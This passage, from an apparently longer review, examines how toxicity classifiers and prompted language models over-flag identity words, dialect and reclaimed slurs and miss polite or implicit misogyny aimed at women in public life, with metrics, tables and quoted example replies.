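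The team tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting about 50 identity words into the same templates, such as "I am a [word] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [word]". For each word they measured the gap between its false-positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total was 74.13 for the original model, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the rebalanced model. No gap can exceed 1, so with about 50 words these totals must cover more than one run. The team trained each model ten times. If the totals cover all ten runs, the average gap per word was about 15 percentage points for the original model and about 11 for the rebalanced one.

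The improvement barely reduced general accuracy, with AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments going from 0.960 to 0.959. But more than two thirds of the unevenness remained, and the method helps only with words that somebody has thought to list.

An outside test also supported rebalancing. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) trained a small model on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments that named identities. The model produced fewer identity-related false positives than Perspective, though it was probably no better overall. Perspective had difficulty telling toxicity from negative feeling in tweets that mentioned a group. This could affect replies to politicians who speak about discrimination. For example, a supporter who writes "It's sickening how this country treats Muslims" is angry on the group's behalf.

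### Measuring the bias with AUC

AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment outscores a random harmless one, can be computed for one group at a time. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, define three versions, which differ in the comments they compare:

- Subgroup AUC uses only comments that name the group. It shows whether the classifier can tell toxic from harmless within that group.
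- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that name the group with toxic comments that don't. A low value means that harmless comments about the group score too high, which leads to false positives.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that name the group with harmless comments that don't. A low value means that attacks on the group score too low and the classifier is likely to miss them.

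For example, suppose two harmless replies that name a group score 0.40 and 0.70, and two toxic replies that don't name it score 0.60 and 0.90. Each toxic reply should score higher than each harmless one. The only pair in the wrong order is the harmless reply at 0.70 and the toxic one at 0.60. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75.

Borkan and colleagues, who were also at Jigsaw, used these measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with a later one that included the rebalancing. These are the results on the template sentences:

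| Word | Subgroup AUC, first model | Subgroup AUC, later model | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The first model separated toxic from harmless sentences about homosexual people almost perfectly (subgroup AUC 0.98). But a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" was more likely than not to get a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about someone else (BPSN AUC 0.43). The rebalancing greatly reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

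The improvement was narrower on real comments. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers mark which identities appeared in 450,000 comments from online forums. The later model did better on comments under 100 characters, the main target of the rebalancing, but its performance changed much less across all comments. Scores for short comments mentioning Black people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for that group. Replies on X are mostly short, so they probably benefited more than long comments on news sites.

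The same data suggest why words for women as a group may cause less over-flagging than "gay". Raters found 13.7% of comments that mentioned women toxic, compared with 15.0% for men, 28.4% for homosexual people and 8.0% for all comments. A model trained on these data would therefore learn to associate women slightly with toxicity, but no more than men.

### Equal AUC, unequal false positives

Two groups can have the same AUC and very different false-positive rates, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the false-positive rate depends on how many harmless replies score above the threshold. The next table uses the four scores from the example above and adds four more.

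| Replies | Harmless scores | Toxic scores | AUC within the group | False-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the group | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.95 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Don't name the group | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.90 | 1.00 | 0% |

Within each group, every toxic reply scores higher than every harmless one, so both AUCs are perfect. But scores are higher throughout in the first group, and no single threshold classifies both groups correctly. A threshold of 0.5 flags one of the two harmless replies in the first group and neither of the two in the second. A threshold of 0.75 would remove that false positive but miss the toxic reply at 0.60 in the second group.

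The BPSN AUC of 0.75 reflects this problem, but a smaller shift in scores may not lower it. If the harmless replies that name the group scored 0.52 and 0.58, both would be below the lowest toxic score of 0.60, and the BPSN AUC would be 1. A threshold of 0.5 would still flag both replies.

Borkan and colleagues therefore add a measure called the average equality gap. For harmless comments, it is one half minus the probability that a comment that doesn't name the group outscores one that does. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither tends to score higher. For "gay" in the template sentences, it fell only from 0.48 in the first model to 0.47 in the later one. At 0.47, a harmless sentence with "gay" outscored one without it in about 97% of pairs, even after the fix. How much that affects a count depends on the threshold, so a study needs the false-positive rate for each group at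 the threshold it uses.

### Dialect and reclaimed words

A reply can also get a high score because of how its author writes. African-American English (AAE) is a dialect used by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some other people. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" is an ordinary way of saying "I saw him yesterday." *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective scored the first sentence at 0.95 and the second at 0.06.

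Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Among tweets the workers had not called offensive, the classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. The labels were part of the cause, since the workers called AAE tweets offensive more often.

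An experiment showed that some of the workers' judgements depended on not knowing a tweet's likely dialect. The team asked people whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. When raters saw only the text, they answered "yes" for AAE tweets 42.5% of the time. When the instructions gave the tweet's likely dialect and asked raters to treat it as a clue to the author's race, the figure was 33.1%. The lower figure isn't necessarily the correct one, because three quarters of the raters were white and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

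Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five Twitter datasets and tested them on tweets by users whose language was typical of either Black or white Americans. In almost every comparison, the classifiers flagged tweets from the first group more often. One classifier flagged 17.3% of the first group's tweets as offensive and 6.5% of the second group's.

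Two of the datasets had labels for sexism. The classifiers trained on them flagged tweets as sexist 1.7 and 2.0 times as often in the first set of tweets as in the second. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled the training data for the classifier with the 2.0 ratio, so using raters with relevant knowledge did not prevent the gap.

Nobody had labelled the tweets in this comparison by hand, so some of the gap could reflect real differences between the two sets. To test this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word. Among tweets with "bitch", one classifier labelled 7.4% of the first set and 2.7% of the second as hate speech. Most gaps narrowed and a few reversed, but most remained. These were simple classifiers from 2019, but Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review of Perspective also lists over-flagging of AAE among the tool's documented faults.

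Dialect errors depend on who writes a reply, but studies of politicians usually compare the people who receive replies. These errors can still bias the comparison if politicians attract different audiences. For example, a Black congresswoman whose supporters often write in African American English could seem to get more abuse than a white colleague because the classifier misreads friendly replies. The writer's gender may matter too. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of this research, cites work in which tweets by Black men were significantly more likely to be classified as hateful.

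Reclaimed words cause similar errors. Members of a group sometimes use a slur among themselves as a joke or a sign of belonging, and drag performers may call each other "bitch" with affection. A 2021 study of drag performers' tweets by Dias Oliva and others found that Perspective over-flagged LGBTQ content, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A friend who replies "Bitch, you were fabulous tonight" and a stranger who replies "Bitch, nobody voted for you" use the same word, and Perspective scores only the text. The identity attack score may be the safer choice, since it stayed low for the reclaimed slurs in GPT-HateCheck.

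### German, Hindi and English

The same tweet can also score differently after translation. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The German version typically scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would have removed about ten times more tweets in German than in English.

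Translation can soften an insult, which could explain some of the difference, but Italian tweets scored almost the same as their English translations, and Italian tweets translated into German scored higher than those translated into English. Random summaries of Wikipedia pages also scored higher in German. A few exact values made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault in the model. Nogara and colleagues collected their scores in 2022 and 2023, and Jigsaw may have changed the German model since.

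Using one threshold across Europe would therefore overstate how much abuse German politicians receive compared with Italian ones. Comparing German women with German men is safer because the extra false positives affect both groups, but these errors can still hide a real difference.

Errors can also go the other way when people mix languages. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, give these pairs of scores from Perspective:

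| Sentence | Score | Changed version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| A prayer for suffering "muslims" | 0.67 | The same prayer for suffering "people" | 0.36 |
| A complaint about one-sided "presstitutes" | 0.18 | The same complaint about "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| A Hindi obscenity, then "let it go!" | 0.10 | "Motherfucker, let it go!" | 0.97 |

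The Hindi obscenity means much the same as the English one. "Presstitute", a blend of "press" and "prostitute", is a common insult for journalists in India. So a study of abuse in Indian replies could count a harmless remark about Tamils as abuse and miss a sexual insult to a woman reporter.

Ghosh and colleagues looked for more such words in 73 million tweets from seven countries. They took words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective rated toxic and substituted them for "person" in 33 test sentences. In the Indian data, "muslim", "hindu", "women" and "feminist" belonged to a cluster of words that raised the scores, mostly in sentences that had originally scored mid-range. Indian raters judged these words no more offensive than words that left the scores almost unchanged. Some of the rise may still be justified, since "I really dislike women" is more hostile than "I really dislike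 that person". Nigerian raters found the corresponding Nigerian cluster somewhat offensive, so local judgement doesn't always show that the classifier is wrong.

### Which gaps remain

Several of these gaps remained in 2024. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested Perspective and the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024. In one test, they replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority and kept the rest of the sentence the same. Using "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. The differences for words naming women or Black people were fairly small, and words for Latino people often lowered the score.

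The team also read a sample of 928 false positives to find their causes. Neutral sentences that named a group made up only 6% of Perspective's errors, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services, which suggests that Jigsaw's work on this problem had some lasting effect. Slurs accounted for 23% of Perspective's errors, more than for any other service. These are shares of each service's errors, so they don't show how often each service makes each kind of error. The team thought that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful and had been mislabeled.

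Google's cloud service had the most extreme result, flagging 385 of 400 machine-written sentences about Jewish people. Half of the sentences were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

More recent evidence about women is mixed. In their smaller 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues concluded that bias involving women had mostly been corrected, while bias involving LGBTQ people and people of colour remained. In the ALTO study, however, Perspective flagged 60% of harmless French items about women or gender. Those items were probably harder to classify than the audit's sentences, but they are closer to what a study of gendered hostility has to classify.

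The evidence on prompted language models is thinner, because the 2025 audit included no chat models. The effect of "you" on Claude models shows that a single word can change their output too, but Yue and Vance did not compare groups. Language models may also have inherited some of Perspective's biases. According to the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind used Perspective to filter toxic text out of language models' training data. If Perspective wrongly removes AAE, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, the training data will contain fewer harmless examples of each, and the same kind of shortage caused the trouble with "gay". Researchers who switch from Perspective to a language model therefore still need to test it on each group.

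### Jigsaw's reply and the limits of the fixes

Jigsaw's staff published the failure, the fix and the remaining errors. The company also released the comments labelled for identity and held a public competition to reduce the bias. Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare among commercial providers, and warn that the amount of criticism Perspective has received doesn't show that it was worse than tools nobody can inspect. They also note that Jigsaw never documented who its raters were, so outsiders can measure the remaining gaps but can't trace their causes.

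Dixon and colleagues argued that a biased model is not always unfair, because the effect depends on how it is used. Suppose a model scores every comment containing the word "gay" too high. A site that deletes high-scoring comments will make it harder to talk about gay people, but a site where moderators review the highest scores first may publish those comments sooner than others. This is a reasonable defence of using a biased model for moderation, but not for counting abuse.

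Other proposed fixes make the model rely less on identity words. Garg and colleagues tested one they call blindness, which hides these words from the model. *SS-BERT* penalises the model during training for giving them too much importance. Either could help prevent false flags on sentences like "I am a gay man". But gendered hostility often depends on these words. "Women can't be trusted with a budget" is sexist only because of its first word, and without that word a model would have no basis for scoring the sentence differently from "Teenagers can't be trusted with a budget".

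## Which gendered hostility do the classifiers miss?

Many hostile replies to women in public life use no rude word and, unlike "Women can't be trusted with a budget", name no group, so a toxicity classifier has few cues to detect. Missing these replies makes a count of abuse too low, the opposite effect of over-flagging.

### Five forms, with and without warning words

Gendered hostility in replies takes five common forms, each of which can be crude or polite. The replies in this table are invented.

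| Form | With words a toxicity model has learned | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist slur or nickname | "Shut up, you stupid cow." | "Run along, Barbie." |
| Sexual remark | "Nice tits, shame about the speech." | "I could listen to her all night, if you know what I mean." |
| Comment on looks | "God, you're an ugly old hag." | "Does nobody at the ministry own a mirror?" |
| Denial of competence or credibility | "You're a lying idiot, like every woman in that party." | "Sweet. Now can we hear from whoever wrote the plan?" |
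| Order to leave public life | "Piss off back to your kids." | "Your little ones must miss you. Perhaps it's time." |

Toxicity models are best at detecting slurs, swearing and crude sexual terms. Detoxify gave a high score to "Women are not as smart as men", but that sentence openly disparages a group. In the right-hand column, the reader has to infer the insult from knowing how people talk down to women.

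Real replies contain all of these forms. Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, cite a study of tweets to Spanish politicians which found that women received a disproportionate share of infantilising words and remarks on appearance. Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026), in *MISO-BR*, found similar patterns in Brazilian social media posts. Some posts sexualised women, told them how to behave, or threatened or approved of violence. Others denied women's intelligence, often by calling a woman who had raised her voice mad or unhinged.

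### Five thousand tweets about Amber Heard

Strathern and Pfeffer's study shows how Perspective scores each form. They collected 266,579 tweets from 2019 to 2021 that contained the account name of Amber Heard, an actress who had accused her then husband, the actor Johnny Depp, of domestic violence. They sorted the 5,000 most retweeted into eleven classes of misogyny, four explicit and seven implicit, with a separate class called "other" for everything else.

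Two annotators read each tweet, including its images and any linked pages or videos. One of them, who had helped to design the classes, later settled their disagreements. Before that, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.78 for explicit misogyny, 0.74 for implicit misogyny and 0.87 for other tweets. A tweet could belong to several classes, but one with both explicit and implicit misogyny counted as explicit. Explicit tweets made up 35.6% of the total, implicit tweets 30.3% and other tweets 34.1%. The mean toxicity scores of these groups were 0.57, 0.49 and 0.19.

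| Class | Kind | What it covers | Tweets | Mean toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered personal attack | Explicit | Sexist swearing, sexual attacks, stereotypes | 730 | 0.62 |
| Personal insult | Explicit | Slurs, denigration, harmful wishes | 1,649 | 0.59 |
| Taking a position | Implicit | Calling her the perpetrator, not the victim | 181 | 0.58 |
| Intellectual inferiority | Explicit | Calling her a liar, psychotic or manipulative | 1,325 | 0.58 |
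| Speculation | Implicit | Casting doubt on her credibility | 305 | 0.57 |
| Imputation | Implicit | Claiming she wants revenge, money or attention | 556 | 0.56 |
| Scepticism | Implicit | Distrust of her account | 461 | 0.53 |
| Call for action | Explicit | Demands for punishment, prison or a boycott | 681 | 0.50 |
| Demonstration of power | Implicit | Support for the man | 459 | 0.44 |
| Allegation | Implicit | Evidence against her account | 546 | 0.42 |
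| Cynicism or sarcasm | Implicit | Indirect contempt | 367 | 0.36 |

Strathern and Pfeffer conclude that Perspective recognises explicit misogyny to some extent but fails on implicit misogyny. The distribution of scores supports this better than the averages, which are weak evidence because the implicit tweets scored much closer to the explicit ones than to the rest. Scores for explicit tweets peaked above 0.7, the usual threshold, while scores for implicit tweets were spread almost evenly, with more very low scores than very high ones. If the spread had been perfectly even, a count at that threshold would have missed about 70% of the implicit tweets.

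One of the missed tweets calmly thanked Heard for "proving that male victims will never be taken seriously". Perspective gave it 0.28 for toxicity and 0.26 for identity attack, because only someone who knows the case would recognize the sarcasm. A joke that Heard would always be known for fouling Depp's bed scored 0.69 for toxicity and 0.74 for identity attack, apparently because of one crude word.

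It is less clear that all eleven classes measure misogyny. The "other" class held tweets that supported Heard, neutral tweets and advertising, so a hostile tweet about her had to be assigned to a misogyny class. A tweet calling her the perpetrator was classed as "taking a position", and one demanding justice for Depp outside a film studio as "demonstration of power". Many people would see these as taking sides in a dispute between two people. By this reference's definitions, some of them are hostile to a woman without being gendered hostility, and some are barely hostile. Perspective's middling scores for such tweets may therefore be right.

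The same design also explains why almost none of the "other" tweets scored as toxic. Strathern and Pfeffer infer from this result that Perspective produced no false positives. But a test for false positives needs harmless tweets that look hostile, such as angry defences of a woman politician or rude arguments about policy, rather than advertising.

The study also covers one target in one celebrity dispute. It selected tweets by popularity, and these were mentions, many of which were not replies. The annotators could use pictures and videos that Perspective never received. The figures of 0.57 and 0.49 therefore don't measure what share of sexist replies to politicians Perspective would catch. The study does show how a hostile message can contain none of the words the model has learned to react to.

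### "Climate Barbie"

ParityBOT, which answered toxic tweets to women candidates with encouraging ones, similarly missed most tweets containing a gendered nickname. In 2017 a Canadian member of parliament called Catherine McKenna, then the environment minister, "climate Barbie". He apologised, but other people were still using the name in 2021, more than a year after she had left that post. Comer and colleagues report that Perspective gave the phrase a toxicity score of 0.06. During Canada's 2019 election, the bot flagged 24 of the 471 tweets it collected containing the phrase.

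Two other names gave similar results. Critics of Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, called her "Cindy" to belittle her, and the bot flagged 24 of 685 tweets with that name. Opponents of Kamala Harris mocked her first name as "Commala", and 14 of 589 such tweets (2.4%) scored above 0.9 for toxicity, compared with 4.0% of all tweets to her account.

Nobody read the 447 tweets, so the number of real misses is uncertain. Some people presumably quoted "Climate Barbie" to condemn it, and many tweets with "Cindy" may have been about another Cindy. Some of the tweets may also have scored between 0.7 and the bot's high threshold of 0.9. Still, a phrase that scores 0.06 adds almost nothing to a tweet's score, so a tweet containing it scores high only if something else in it is rude. About half of the flags that reviewers checked in New Zealand were also wrong, so the bot's totals contained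 large errors in both directions.

A keyword search would find every tweet with "Climate Barbie", and for a known nickname it works better than Perspective. But a researcher has to know the nickname first, and the search can't distinguish people who use it from people who object to it.

### Open hatred of women

Perspective does detect hatred of women, despite its trouble with nicknames. The test suite HateCheck contains 421 sentences that differ only in the group they name, such as "I hate women" and "I hate immigrants". *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested Perspective's identity attack score on them in December 2020, with a threshold of 0.5. Perspective classified 80.5% of the sentences about women correctly, and between 79.6% and 80.8% of those about each of six other groups.

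Two BERT models that Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned on Twitter data did much worse. The first was right on only 34.9% of the sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The second was right on 52.3% for women. Both models had the same architecture, so the differences between them must come from their training data. Raters had labelled the tweets in the first dataset as hateful, offensive or neither, and the team merged the last two labels into "not hateful". The raters may have tended to label abuse of women as merely offensive, which would have trained the model to classify it as not hateful, but the test can't confirm this.

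These sentences are easier to classify than real replies because their hatred is usually explicit. They contain no misogynistic tropes, which Röttger and colleagues suggest later tests should include. Equal accuracy on "I hate women" and "I hate immigrants" therefore does not show whether a classifier would catch "Your little ones must miss you". Replies to a female politician also tend to attack her rather than women as a group, so an identity attack score built around groups may miss them.

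### Classifiers trained on sexism

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune a model on examples of sexism, which requires a labelling scheme. Guest and colleagues published an influential scheme in 2021, along with 6,567 labelled Reddit posts. It divides misogynistic content into pejoratives, descriptions of misogynistic treatment, disparagement of women, and gendered personal attacks. The last category is the most useful for studying replies because it covers attacks on an individual woman that use her gender against her.

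The 2023 shared task Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS), a competition in which teams built models for the same data, classified sexism in more detail. It used 20,000 posts from Reddit and from Gab, a lightly moderated social network. In task A, models predicted whether a post was sexist. In task B, they sorted sexist posts into threats, derogation, animosity and prejudiced discussion, and in task C, into eleven finer classes. Animosity includes much of the subtler sexism, such as stereotypes and backhanded compliments.

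*HausaNLP at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) shows how quickly performance falls as the classes get finer. HateBERT and XLM-T, a multilingual model adapted to tweets, both had an F1 of 0.82 on task A. XLM-T scored 0.60 on task B and 0.36 on task C. Telling the model each post's broad class raised its task C score only to 0.42. A study could use such a model to estimate how many replies are sexist, but could not rely on it to show that remarks on looks had become more common while slurs had declined.

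Passos and colleagues compared a BERT-type model with four older classifiers based on the frequency of words and word pairs, using a corpus of 896 Portuguese-language texts, half of them misogynistic. The older classifiers found only 50% to 60% of the misogynistic texts in the test set. BERTimbau, a Brazilian BERT, found 82%, with a precision of 84% and an F1 of 0.83. The higher recall suggests that BERTimbau recognised some misogyny that contained no telltale word, though nobody checked this text by text.

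The 84% precision depends on half the texts being misogynistic. BERTimbau flagged 15.6% of the non-misogynistic texts. Passos and colleagues calculate that precision would be 22% if 5% of texts were misogynistic, a share they call a generous estimate for replies to a public figure. Precision would be 5% if 1% of texts were misogynistic.

Even the F1 of 0.83 may be too high. The team found about 40% of the texts by searching X for terms linked to misogyny, and took the other 60% from an older corpus that supplied a disproportionate share of the harmless examples. A model can therefore raise its score by recognising a text's source. The team also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard 259 posts that it labelled neutral before any human saw them. If it discarded ironic or coded misogyny, the test set is easier to classify than real replies.

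### Why the models transfer poorly

Many researchers cannot label their own data and hope that a model trained on other data will work. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) tested this by training a classifier on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, the same kind of data as Jigsaw's, and using it on sexist tweets. The classifier was poorly suited to them. Wikipedia editors argue mostly about articles, and none of the coherent topics that the paper extracted from their comments was strongly associated with sexism, so the classifier had few examples of it to learn from.

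Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, measured the loss directly. She collected 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer, and labelled them as misogyny, gender stereotyping or neutral. She compared models trained on these comments with models trained on general abuse from a Polish site's moderation records. The table gives F1 scores for separating harmful comments from neutral ones.

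| Model | General abuse | Misogyny, without training on it | Misogyny, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on general abuse | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| HerBERT, trained on general abuse | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Bielik-Guard, a general safety model | 0.88 | 0.63 | – |
| HerBERT-Guard, a general safety model | 0.75 | 0.69 | – |

The two models trained on general abuse made opposite errors. About 84 of the 174 test comments were misogynistic or stereotyping, but Gajewska's figures imply that BERT flagged about 61 comments and HerBERT about 121. A researcher who reused either model would have got a wrong count without knowing whether it was too high or too low. The performance of HerBERT-Guard, which was trained on a wider range of harms, fell much less, though it was lower to begin with.

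Training on the same controversy probably explains part of the recovery in the last column. A model trained on several hundred comments about Lewandowska learns what her critics accuse her of, which would not help it classify comments about a finance minister.

Classifiers also do worse on comments from countries they weren't trained on. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had local annotators label 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, first for whether they referred to gender and then for whether they did so in a negative, neutral or positive way. A small model called SetFit, trained on comments from all three countries, averaged an F1 of 0.67 on the second question. When it was trained on two countries and tested on the third, the average fell to 0.47. A model trained only on the country being tested did better than one trained on the other two, even though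 it had seen fewer comments, so the drop comes from local differences and not from a lack of data. In Nigeria, for example, a comment may combine English, Pidgin and Igbo, and the annotators disagreed about whether phrases like "man must hustle" were descriptions, praise or stereotypes.

### What language models now catch

Prompted language models need no labelled examples. Koch and colleagues compared two such models, both newer than the GPT-4 in Jarman's study, with trained classifiers and Detoxify's multilingual model. The first column of figures gives the average F1 for detecting whether a comment refers to gender, and the other columns give the F1 for each way of referring to it.

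| Model | Refers to gender | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, multilingual | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| SetFit, trained on the comments | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-nano, prompted | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Detoxify scored 0.35 on negative comments, the clearest sign here of what a toxicity model misses. The "negative" class includes polite sexism, such as restrictive ideas about how women should behave, so a tool built to find rudeness could not have found all of it. GPT-5.4 scored more than twice as high without any training on these comments, and SetFit matched GPT-5.4 at a fraction of the cost.

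All the trained and prompted models were better at detecting references to gender than at judging whether they were negative, neutral or positive. Of the comments in a random sample that referred to gender and had an agreed label, 18% were negative, 67% were neutral and 16% were positive. A study that counted every gendered reply as hostile would therefore be wrong about four times out of five. On the random sample, GPT-5.4's average F1 for judging the reference was 0.53, compared with 0.64 for SetFit. GPT-5-nano also did much worse on comments in local or mixed languages than on English ones.

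Some prompted models raise few false alarms. In *Beyond Binary Moderation*, Dev, Sultana and Bosu (2025) refined a prompt for GPT-4o through 20 versions on comments from the software site GitHub. The final version wrongly flagged 6 of 1,000 neutral comments and found 77% of the 440 sexist, misogynistic or anti-LGBTQ+ ones. At those rates, precision would be about 87% if only 5% of comments were hostile, compared with 22% for BERTimbau. The comparison favors GPT-4o because most neutral comments on GitHub are about code and don't resemble abuse, and because the team refined the prompt on the same comments it used for the final test.

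Prompt wording had a large effect. With early versions of the prompt, GPT-4o found no examples of a category called "victim blaming". Dev and colleagues renamed it "dismissing", described the behaviour in concrete terms and added examples, and the F1 rose from 0 to 0.86. The new name described something visible in the text, so the model no longer had to infer an intention, as the abstract name had required.

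GPT-4o's remaining misses were concentrated in some of the forms of hostility that a toxicity model also misses. It labelled 22 of 40 remarks on looks as neutral, along with 21 of 40 that discredited someone's ability and 16 of 40 that sexually objectified someone. But the categories assigned to some remarks are debatable. For example, the missed remarks on looks include the joke "Two dyslexics walk into a bra", which doesn't comment on anyone's appearance.

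Context helps classifiers detect hostility that the wording doesn't make explicit. Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026), in *RAGing Against Misogyny*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 1,120 Italian Facebook comments that annotators had judged implicitly misogynistic. With an English prompt and only the comment, it recognised 77%. When it also received the headline of the news story the comment appeared under, it recognised 89%. Passages from two books on misogyny raised the best result to 92%.

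A headline proposed Elena Cecchettin, whose sister Giulia had been murdered by an ex-boyfriend, as woman of the year. One commenter told her to keep the "dignified silence" expected of relatives. The comment contains no insult, but it orders her to leave public life. Given only the comment and headline, the model generated an explanation that treated it as a remark about women being exploited for attention. When the model was also given a Wikipedia article about the murder, its explanation identified the underlying assumption that women who speak publicly about their suffering lack dignity.

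These figures measure only recall, because every comment in the test was misogynistic. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, so the test can't show whether the headline helped the model recognise misogyny or just made it answer "yes" more often. On another 2,344 English messages, which contained more slurs and crude jokes, adding passages from the two books lowered the share the model recognised from 97% to 72%.

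### Boundary cases

Replies that speak out against sexism are often the hardest for current models to classify. Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, studied 1,343 tweets about women members of the UK parliament in 2022. Many came from days of controversy, such as after a newspaper reported that Angela Rayner had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract Boris Johnson. Annotators labelled each tweet as sexist, anti-sexist or neither. When three annotators labelled a tweet and disagreed, the tweet was given the minority's label, so a single vote could get it labelled sexist.

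Five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, then classified the same tweets. The best average F1 across the three classes was 0.54. The models labeled too many tweets as sexist, even by this generous standard, and often applied that label to tweets that objected to sexism.

These models are far weaker than the current leaders, but the problem persists. In the GENDIS test, GPT-5.4's F1 for positive comments was 0.50, and the models tested most often mistook supportive comments for negative ones. Calls for women's safety, for example, mention violence and rape as often as threats do. Perspective did worse in 2020, when it correctly classified only 16% of the HateCheck sentences that quoted hate to condemn it.

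Classifiers also have trouble detecting stereotypes that aren't openly hostile. Gajewska's example is a Polish saying that a peasant woman can leave the cowshed but the cowshed will never leave her. She classed it as gender stereotyping, although it could equally be contempt for rural people expressed with a feminine noun. BERT had an F1 of 0.20 on this class even after training on it, and HerBERT-Guard reached 0.67. Neither figure is reliable, because only about nine of the test comments were stereotypes.

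The reference labels are uncertain here too. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 labelled Gajewska's comments, and she settled only the cases where they disagreed. An expert independently labelled 100 comments, and GPT-5.5's labels matched the expert's on 79 and Grok 4.3's on 73. A classifier trained on these labels may also miss whatever both language models missed.

For comparing women and men, the most important distinction is between gendered hostility and other hostility towards women. Passos and colleagues asked three annotators to make this distinction, who disagreed on 129 of 816 texts. The disagreements were concentrated in texts with quoted misogyny, irony, or unflattering adjectives applied to women. "Que mulher besta!!", roughly "What a stupid woman!!", split the annotators two to one. It could be a remark about one person's stupidity, in which "woman" only identifies her sex, as "man" would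 in "What a stupid man!!", or it could draw on the idea that women are stupid. The team kept the majority's label and marked the text as disputed. Had it kept only the 687 unanimous texts, the remaining misogyny would have been more explicit and every model would have scored higher.

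## Are the classifiers equally accurate when the target is a woman and when the target is a man?

Misses and false flags distort a comparison of women and men only if they are more common for one sex than the other. Whether they are depends on what counts as treating women and men consistently, and researchers use three different tests of consistency.

| Kind of consistency | What it requires | Example of a failure |
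|---|---|---|
| Swap consistency | The score stays the same when only the gendered words change | "This woman is a fool" scores 0.8 and "This man is a fool" scores 0.6 |
| Equal error rates | Recall and the false-positive rate are the same for replies to women and replies to men | The classifier finds 84% of the toxic replies to men and 66% of those to women |
| Equal harm | Messages that people find equally harmful get the same score | People find an insult worse when a woman receives it, but its score doesn't change |

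A classifier that reads only the text can be perfectly swap-consistent and still fail the other two tests. For example, suppose a classifier replaces "woman" and "man" with "person" before scoring, so that swapping the words can't affect the result. It detects 90% of crude abuse and 30% of polite abuse, whoever receives it. If 90% of toxic replies to men are crude but only 60% of those to women are, it will detect 84% of the toxic replies to men and 66% of those to women.

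| Kind of toxic reply | Share found | Replies to men | Found | Replies to women | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 90 | 81 | 60 | 54 |
| Polite | 30% | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| Total | | 100 | 84 | 100 | 66 |

The classifier misses 34% of the toxic replies to women and 16% of those to men. It treats the same sentence the same way whether the target is a woman or a man, and the whole gap arises because toxic replies to women include a larger share of the kinds it misses more often.

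Those proportions are invented, but the mix does differ in practice. Jarman found that women in US state legislatures received twice as much gendered hostility as men, in addition to the general hostility both received. False positives can differ for the same reason. Among comments that Perspective rated far more toxic than Kumar and colleagues' participants did, 82% were harmless profanity, such as "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". A politician whose followers swear harmlessly will therefore get more false positives than one whose followers don't.

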